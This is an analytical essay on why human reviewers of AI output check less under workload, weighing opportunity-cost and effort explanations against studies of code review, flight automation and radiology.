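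*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the most efficient way to divide attention between the tasks in a flight simulation and compares it with what people did in an earlier experiment. In this model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others did, but they improved over time.

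This result supports only part of the objection. People with the reliable machine were not sampling optimally, so the objection doesn't justify their behaviour. But complacency should grow as someone comes to trust a machine, whereas these people improved. The conclusion also depends on the costs the modellers chose. In the pilot example, if faults were ten times rarer, the pilot should stop looking once R passed 1 point a minute instead of 10.

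### Eyes, trust and exerted effort

In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018) recorded where people looked while they did an easy or hard manual tracking task and monitored a system with the help of an imperfect warning signal. Participants looked less at the monitoring display when the tracking was harder. This is direct evidence that a concurrent task can draw people's eyes away from an automated one.

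Participants also trusted the warning signal less when the tracking was harder, which is surprising if people neglect a machine because they trust it. In a later experiment by Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2020), trust was higher under a heavier task load when the situation involved risk. Because trust changed in opposite directions in the two experiments, it is a poor substitute for a record of what people looked at.

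The harder tracking task raised the opportunity cost of looking away, even though the reward for good tracking stayed the same. The marker moved faster, so it drifted further during a one-second glance elsewhere, and each glance harmed tracking more. Making a continuous task harder tends to have this effect, so either the added difficulty or the higher opportunity cost could explain why people looked away less.

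This is consistent with the earlier prediction that harder work waiting in the queue leaves checking unchanged or increases it. A difficult scan in the queue doesn't change while the radiologist finishes the current one, but she can lose track of a moving marker, and perhaps of a conversation with a surgeon, while her attention is elsewhere.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) studied a task closer to AI review in *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*. Medical students prescribed medicines for simple or complex cases in a simulated computer system, whose safety alerts were correct, incorrect or switched off. Students who missed prescribing errors the system failed to flag had a lower cognitive load than those who caught them, although the researchers had expected more mistakes under a higher load.

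This is probably because load partly reflects how much effort a person chooses to make. A student who leaves the safety check to the computer has less to do, so their load is lower and they miss more errors. High load on a prescriber or a radiologist can therefore come from checking or from something that interferes with it. The experiment also had no second task whose value could be compared with that of checking, because the complexity came from the prescribing itself.

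People can also respond to a demanding task by handing off part of it. In *Offloading under cognitive load* (2023), Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues asked people to follow several moving targets among distractors on a screen, first alone and then with a computer partner to which they could hand over as many targets as they liked. People handed over some of the targets and tracked the rest more accurately than they had alone. They behaved similarly when they knew in advance that the partner never made mistakes.

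People kept a few targets even when their partner was flawless, although anyone who simply disliked the effort should have handed over all of them. The opportunity-cost model would predict this, because people had no second task to use the freed attention on and so lost little by keeping some targets. They may also have wanted something to do, or thought the experimenters expected them to take part. A useful follow-up would pay people for a different task while they decided how much to hand over.

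### When the AI is the second task

Besides the outside tasks discussed so far, an AI tool can itself create work that competes for attention, because a person has to ask it questions, read its replies and compare them with the material she is working on.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured how much attention 20 computer science students gave to reading code and answering questions about it. Each student read six pieces of code, about 30 to 70 lines long, and took a short quiz after each. For three of the pieces, they could use Google's Gemini chatbot on a second screen while reading, but not during the quiz. During both the reading and the quiz, a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and students pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more attention. Unlike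 a flash, a buzz doesn't require the eyes, which students were using to read. This matters if tasks interfere most when they use the same sense.

Students responded 11.2% more slowly overall when they had the chatbot. The difference was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the quiz, after the chatbot was removed. Typing can't explain the slowdown, because the researchers excluded periods when students were typing. Average quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 after reading with the chatbot and 3.23 after reading without it. Most scores were near the maximum, so a benefit on harder code could have gone undetected.

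These experimental results suggest that AI assistance took up attention. The size of the effect is less certain than the 8,048 recorded responses might suggest, because they came from only 20 students. The statistical model allowed students to differ in their usual speed, but apparently not in how much the chatbot slowed them down. If that slowdown varied a lot between students, the evidence is much weaker than the number of responses implies.

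We also can't tell how much of the extra attention went into checking. Some students said they compared the chatbot's explanation with their own reading, especially when the code was complex. Others said they used it to get an overview or to confirm what they already thought. About a quarter mostly read the explanations instead of the code. A student in that last group could work hard to follow a long reply without checking any of it.

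Students who had used the chatbot responded more slowly during the quiz, which White and colleagues think is because they understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. But the students could also have been tired from the extra reading, or have been comparing the code with an explanation they remembered. An experiment could test whether tiredness was the cause by adding a few minutes' rest before the quiz, which should remove tiredness but not a poor understanding.

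The model from Kurzban and colleagues implies that reading should feel more effortful when it leaves less attention to spare. The students' responses to the buzzer indicated less spare attention, but their ratings on two questionnaires about workload and difficulty did not differ significantly with and without the chatbot.

This counts only slightly against the model. The students may have had nothing much better to think about, or the benefit they felt from the help may have offset the strain. They also filled in the questionnaires after the quiz, so their ratings may have covered a period when the chatbot was closed. With 20 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in how they felt. The result is stronger evidence that asking reviewers whether an AI tool has made their work easier won't reliably show how much attention it takes.

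The chatbot was demanding to use, and it may also have been valuable because it could help with the quiz. But the experimenters didn't vary its usefulness or pay students for anything else, and students couldn't move on until a minimum reading time had passed. The slower responses are therefore evidence about the demands of using the chatbot, but not about the value of what students could otherwise have done with their time.

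In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) extend the worry to AI systems that produce more material than anyone can review. They offer an argument and a proposed design, but no experiment. They imagine that a sailor who helps operate a submarine's combat system also monitors cybersecurity alerts from a network of nearly a thousand nodes. An AI classifies the alerts and gives step-by-step reasons, which the sailor is supposed to review. A serious intrusion can appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software.

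In a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, security teams on land received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false alarms. On those figures, a team could handle about 1,480 alerts a day, roughly twice the 760 or so that were real, so it would have enough time for the real ones if it knew which they were. Step-by-step reasons might help a team find them, but reading the reasons uses some of that time.

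In the checking rule, a written justification can raise d, the chance that a check catches an error, but it also raises t, the time the check takes. Conklin and colleagues propose showing a busy sailor only the riskiest step of the AI's reasoning, and the whole chain when the sailor has time. The submarine's own instruments would provide the estimate of the sailor's workload. A high load would be, for example, more than 15 nearby vessels, three or more manoeuvres in an hour, or a torpedo in the water.

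These signals reflect both how much the sailor's other work matters and how demanding it is. A torpedo makes that work matter far more, while three manoeuvres in an hour mainly make it harder. The system would respond to both by holding back low-risk alerts. That may be a reasonable policy, but researchers couldn't tell from its records whether sailors check less because their other work matters more or because they can't do that work and check as well.

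The proposal separates load from the chance that an attack is under way, which it estimates from open communication links. In the rule, this is closest to p, the chance that an unchecked alert hides something real. A routine exchange of messages may bring low load but high exposure to such an attack, while evading a torpedo with all links closed brings high load but low exposure. An experiment on busy reviewers should also separate the two, since people may check less at busy times simply because they expect fewer errors then.

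Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that instrument readings can predict when people review badly, a hypothesis. They also accept that if a system handles more alerts by itself at busy times, sailors could learn to approve whatever it does. To counter this, they would log every alert the system hid and make people review a sample of alerts at intervals. These forced reviews could also measure how well sailors check at busy times when they can't choose whether to check.

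### Separating value from demand

None of these studies separates the value of a second task from its demands. Researchers have more often changed the value of checking itself, for instance by making people accountable for their work. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights with automated aids. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes two studies, with students and commercial pilots, in which people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

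Feeling accountable is different from being made accountable, since a conscientious pilot may feel responsible and check the instruments whatever the experimenter says. In any case, accountability changes the consequences of an error for the person, but not the value of other work.

A better design would independently vary how hard the second task is and how much money reviewers lose by neglecting it. Reviewers could examine AI recommendations while listening to a stream of spoken numbers. In the easy version, they would press a key when they hear a seven. In the hard version, they would press it when a number matches the one two places earlier. They would earn money for each correct press.

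In the tracking experiments, each glance away from the task hurt performance more when the task was harder. An experimenter can correct for this by measuring the loss first and then adjusting the pay. In a practice round, every reviewer looks at the evidence for exactly ten seconds at a time while the numbers continue. Suppose each look makes people miss an average of half a signal in the easy version and two signals in the hard one. The experimenter can then set the pay per signal so that reviewers lose the same amount of money per look in both versions.

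| Second task | Pay per signal when a check costs 2 cents | Pay per signal when a check costs 8 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 cents | 16 cents |
| Hard | 1 cent | 4 cents |

Two of the four groups earn 4 cents a signal, one with the easy task and one with the hard task. Comparing only those two would repeat the problem with the tracking task, because a check costs four times as much in the hard version. The informative comparisons are between groups in the same row, where only the price of a check differs, and between groups in the same column, where only the difficulty differs.

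Suppose the AI's error rate and the loss for each accepted error are the same as in the proposed experiment with receipts, so a check that catches 80% of errors is again worth 4.8 cents. If only the price of attention matters, reviewers should check when it costs 2 cents and stop when it costs 8, whichever version of the task they are doing. If the hard task reduces capacity so that a check catches only 40% of errors, the check is still worth 2.4 cents, so reviewers should keep checking when it costs 2 cents but will catch fewer errors. If they check less in the hard version even though the price is the same and their checks are just as good, the combined effort of both tasks is probably putting them off. These conclusions are all derived from the assumptions above.

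To compare the quality of checks of equal length, the experimenter would still need some ten-second checks that reviewers can't shorten or skip. During some of these, the numbers should pause without any loss of pay. If reviewers then catch as many errors in the hard version as in the easy one, the numbers were only occupying their capacity, not reducing it. If they catch fewer, the hard task has tired them or they are still thinking about it.

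Reviewers should also rate the strain of each check. The opportunity-cost model implies higher ratings when a check costs 8 cents than when it costs 2, even if the numbers are equally easy to follow. An intrinsic cost of control implies higher ratings when the numbers are harder to follow, even if the check costs the same. A researcher who varies both price and difficulty in one experiment could find that each theory is partly right, and estimate how much of the strain each explains.

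## Whether skipping checks at busy times is a sensible use of attention

A radiologist who checks less when she is busy may be using her attention well. With sixty patients waiting, she can't examine everything the software flags without delaying another patient's diagnosis. The explanations of why busy people check less don't show whether they should check more.

### The case for skipping

Under the checking rule, it can be better to skip a check. In the earlier example, the software is wrong on 5% of ordinary findings, and a two-minute check catches 80% of those errors, so each check prevents an average loss of 4 points. Suppose a minute of other work is worth 3 points. A radiologist who spends an hour checking 30 of these findings prevents a loss of 120 points but gives up work worth 180. If she skips all 30, she lets through about one more error but comes out 60 points ahead on average.

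So an accepted error doesn't prove that she should have checked, just as a missed signal doesn't prove that a pilot looked at a gauge too rarely. We need to know which checks she skipped. She used her attention well if she skipped the trivial findings and still checked the serious ones, but not if she skipped whatever came up late in the shift.

Some software developers describe allocating their attention this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents, programs that plan and carry out coding tasks by themselves. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "just run wild". Checking a prototype is less useful because a fault in it does little harm.

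This defence of skipping assumes that the reviewer's time is worth as much to her as to the people who depend on her, that she judges its value correctly, and that she knows how often the AI is wrong. Critics can question all three assumptions.

### When the reviewer and the patient face different prices

Suppose a hospital pays its radiologists a bonus for finished reports, so each minute is worth 1 point to a radiologist. If she misses an error, the patient loses 100 points but she loses only 20, because she never hears about most of her mistakes. Ten other patients are waiting, and each loses 0.05 points a minute. With these invented figures, a two-minute check has a different value for her than for the patients.

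| | Radiologist | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss the check prevents | 0.8 points | 4 points |
| Value of the two minutes | 2 points | 1 point |
| Net value of checking | −1.2 points | +3 points |

Skipping the check is best for the radiologist, but the patients lose 3 points on average each time she skips it. If she also finds checking unpleasant, she has another reason to skip it that doesn't benefit the patients.

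A defender of skipping can reply that the radiologist is responding sensibly to how much other work she must give up to check, and that the hospital sets this and can change it. That is a fair defence of her, but patients are still worse off because of her decision.

The mismatch can also lead to too much checking. Suppose the software is wrong about only 1% of a certain kind of finding, and a check takes one minute. If colleagues' blame for a miss would lose the radiologist 500 points, the check is worth 4 points to her. With 60 patients waiting, the check saves patients 0.8 points, but the delay loses them 3. She would check even though the patients would be better off if she didn't.

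In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), Alami, Paja and Tiwari describe both kinds of pressure. They interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI tools. Some read AI-written code line by line because they would have to answer for it, and one said that without this responsibility the work "would be a lot faster". But the company also rated employees on how far they had adopted AI, which several described as pressure to use it more.

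These accounts are good evidence that developers feel pulled in both directions. They can't show whether the developers checked too much or too little, because nobody measured how many errors they caught by reading or what else they could have achieved in that time.

### Misjudging how much time AI saves

A reviewer whose interests match her patients' can still skip the wrong checks if she misjudges the value of her time. Two preregistered studies from 2026 suggest that people misjudge how much time AI saves, which is one factor in that value.

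In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues asked 401 people to predict how long simple tasks would take, alone and with help. They randomly assigned another 836 people to do the tasks either alone or with a chatbot. The 24 tasks included naming an Olympic medallist and summarising an article, and each took less than five minutes.

People expected the chatbot to save them 68.5 seconds per task, but it made no significant difference to the time overall, although it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. People predicted their unaided times accurately, but tasks with the chatbot took about 58 seconds longer than they expected.

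The chatbot did make the tasks feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. People who said they disliked thinking expected larger time savings, which fits this suggestion.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three further studies of 2,691 people by the same team. In one, 600 people made predictions and 1,001 did the tasks.

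| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task, alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time per task, with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Felt effort saved by AI (seven-point scale) | 0.90 points | 0.62 points |

On the easy versions of the tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with the chatbot than without it. This was in large part because they had to write a prompt, which took 48.7 seconds on average across all the tasks.

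Neither study was about checking AI advice, so any conclusion about checking is an inference. Suppose a professional expects her next task to take 43 seconds with AI, but it will really take 86. She then thinks she can earn twice as many points per minute as she really can, say 3 instead of 1.5. She skips a two-minute check that would prevent a loss of 4 points, because she expects to earn 6 points in that time. She would really earn only 3, so checking would have been better.

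A manager could make the same mistake when setting a quota. If the quota assumed 43 seconds per task, employees would have time to finish only half of it, and they might skip checks to make up the difference.

This objection also has a reply. People judged their own unaided work well, and a radiologist who checks a finding mostly relies on her own eyes and knowledge. She has also read thousands of scans and can see how many she finishes in an hour. The online participants had no such practice, and the researchers timed them with a hidden clock.

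But experience with AI may not correct the error by itself. In the last of the three studies, people who had just done two tasks with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The study was one short session, so it doesn't show what months of practice would do. But in the study with 1,237 people, how often people used AI in daily life didn't predict how badly they misjudged the time.

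How tiring a check feels can differ from how long it takes, which is a further problem for a reviewer who decides whether to check by how tiring it feels. Kurzban and colleagues' opportunity-cost model can explain this difference, because a chatbot may free some of the mental processes a task needs without making the task shorter. But every minute of delay leaves the patients waiting for their results worse off, however easy that minute feels to the radiologist.

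### Not knowing how often the AI is wrong

The checking rule also depends on p, the chance that the AI is wrong, and reviewers may have little idea what p is. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge its work. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

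In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave mathematical problems to students and staff at a German institute. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were right, but the figure for believing the answer was right was 34.6 percentage points higher. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence in AI. Each round had 21 to 36 participants, and the question about belief was for people who had used ChatGPT, so the two percentages may describe different groups.

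But a reviewer doesn't need to know p exactly. When the radiologist's time is worth 1 point a minute, checking an ordinary finding on her list is worthwhile if the software is wrong more than 2.5% of the time. At 3 points a minute, the threshold rises to 7.5%. If she knows only that the error rate is between 4% and 7%, she should check when her time is worth 1 point a minute and skip when it is worth 3.

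Small mistakes about p also do little harm. If the true rate is 8% and her time is worth 3 points a minute, she loses only 0.4 points on average by skipping a check. But if she believes the rate is 2% and it is really 20%, she loses 10 points each time.

A reviewer who skips every check also stops learning about p, so she won't notice if the software gets worse. She could avoid this by checking a random sample even when she is busy, but the sample would have to be fairly large. If the true error rate is 5% and she catches 80% of errors, she would need to check 74 findings to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. That would take her almost two and a half hours. Ten radiologists who pooled their results could do it in about 15 minutes each.

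For the developer working in an unfamiliar language, p is only part of the problem. Someone who barely knows a language will catch few errors in it, so even a long check may not be worth the time. That makes it sensible for the developer to skip the check and, if a colleague knows the language, ask them to do it instead.

### A company that doubled its output

Workplace records can show how review changes when workload rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

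The company reached its goal after ten months. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
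| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval, like a radiologist's click on "agree", is ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

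The opportunity cost of attention probably rose. Developers completed 1.4 pull requests per active day before the mandate and 2.5 at the end. If we spread this output evenly over an eight-hour day, an hour spent reviewing a colleague's code displaced 0.18 of a developer's own pull requests before the mandate and 0.31 at the end. The company's target counted merged pull requests but not how carefully they were reviewed.

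But several other things changed at the same time. Reviewers had more to review, and the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each one probably took longer to check. Towards the end, the company began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review came from company policy rather than from busy reviewers. The records are compatible with all three explanations of why people check less.

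### Why steady quality figures are not enough

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, which leaves open whether the company lost anything by reviewing less.

More lenient reviewers let more changes through, so a steady merge rate is poor evidence that the changes are good. Reversals are better evidence, but engineers can reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. Careful reviewers stop 40 of them, and engineers later notice and reverse 5 of the 10 that get through. The merge rate is 96%, and about 0.5% of merged changes are later reversed.

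Now suppose hurried reviewers stop only 20 faulty changes, so 30 get through. Because fewer people have read the code, engineers might again notice only 5 of them. The merge rate is 98% and the reversal rate is still about 0.5%, but the number of hidden faults has risen from 5 to 25.

He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes soon after a merge. Developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the code wasn't unusually faulty, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code. Their measures also miss service failures and code that later proves hard to maintain.

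Quality may really have held steady, because AI tools reviewed most changes by the end and may have caught errors that people no longer looked for. If the tools did, p fell, and people had less reason to check. He and colleagues point out that researchers have only begun to evaluate such tools.

### Which checks people drop

The case for skipping checks depends on people dropping the least valuable ones, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People at the company they studied were about as likely to review AI-written changes as others, and wrote about 9% more comments on them.

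Other evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may have produced it. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those from people, although maintainers merged them faster.

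*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports the finding that is hardest to reconcile with a sensible use of attention. In open-source projects, contributors with little ownership of the code who worked with AI got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. Without AI, the pattern was reversed. These contributors know the project less well, so we would expect their changes to need more checking. But they may have been doing simpler tasks, which would make less scrutiny reasonable.

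Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with 17 developers give some idea of what a light review involves. The developers often approved an agent's plan and then assumed the agent had followed it. They also skimmed the agent's summaries, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' own company, and the researchers didn't observe them at work, so the interviews can't show how many errors such reviews miss.

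A quick test can also change whether a longer check is worthwhile. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, each error loses 100 points, and a test catches 30% of the errors. After a pass, the chance of an error is still about 3.6%. A two-minute check that catches 80% of the remaining errors would then prevent an average loss of about 2.9 points. The developer should make the check if a minute is worth 1 point but not if it is worth 2, whereas a developer who took the pass as proof would skip it in both cases.

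A hospital could compare how often its radiologists agree with the software on quiet and busy days, but more agreement on busy days would be hard to interpret. The radiologists might be checking less, or those days might bring more routine scans, on which the software is more often right. To distinguish these explanations, the hospital could mix in old scans that the software is known to get wrong and count how many of the errors radiologists catch on each kind of day.

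### What an employer could change

Each explanation suggests a different way to get more of the valuable checks done. The evidence so far comes mostly from laboratory tasks.

| Why people skip checks | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other work is worth more | Protected review time, or targets that count review | Overreliance was lower without clocks in the alien puzzles, but the clocks changed no payoffs. He and colleagues propose review targets but did not test them. |
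| Checking is unpleasant in itself | Higher stakes, or easier checks | Both reduced overreliance in experiments with mazes. |
| Capacity runs short | Fewer simultaneous demands | People in flight simulations noticed automation failures well when monitoring was their only task. |

Protected review time is a period when the radiologist has no other work to turn to. She gives up little by checking then, so she should make even the less valuable checks. But the patients in the queue still wait. If ten patients are each losing 0.05 points a minute, a two-minute check loses them 1 point in total, so it is worth making if it prevents a loss of 4 points. With 60 waiting, the same check loses them 6 points, and the hospital would do better to let her skip it or to bring in another radiologist.

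If radiologists keep hurrying after the pressure ends, as people did in the first alien experiment, a protected hour would achieve more before a rush than after it.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes don't need human review. If the target covered only the number of reviews, people could easily meet it by silently approving changes. Alami and colleagues recommend that companies recognise verification as legitimate work and stop tying expectations about AI use to individual ratings, but they didn't test either change.

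There is clearer evidence that higher stakes help, but some of the maze participants may have trusted the AI less rather than checked it more. Higher stakes may also have a drawback. In the Danish interviews, people who felt personally responsible for AI output described anxiety as well as extra checking.

Making checks easier should help whether people are trying to save time or effort, so an employer can try it without knowing which matters more. The drawn route in the large mazes is the best-tested example. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest showing the agent's intentions and proposed tests beside each code change, but they didn't test this. Any such aid has to save more time than it takes to read.

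Making checks easier may not make review appealing. One of the Danish developers feared a job in which "you are basically reviewing stuff, which nobody likes". The developer may dislike checking itself or regret having less time to build things. If it is regret, the opportunity-cost model explains it without assuming that effort is unpleasant in itself.

The natural remedy for a radiologist whose phone keeps ringing would be to give her fewer demands to handle at once. The department that Banziger and colleagues described shows that hospitals can cut interruptions, but doing so doesn't necessarily improve checking. If a colleague takes the calls, the radiologist has more capacity for the scan and also gives up less by concentrating on it. She might therefore catch more errors under either explanation, and the hospital couldn't tell from the improvement alone which one was right.
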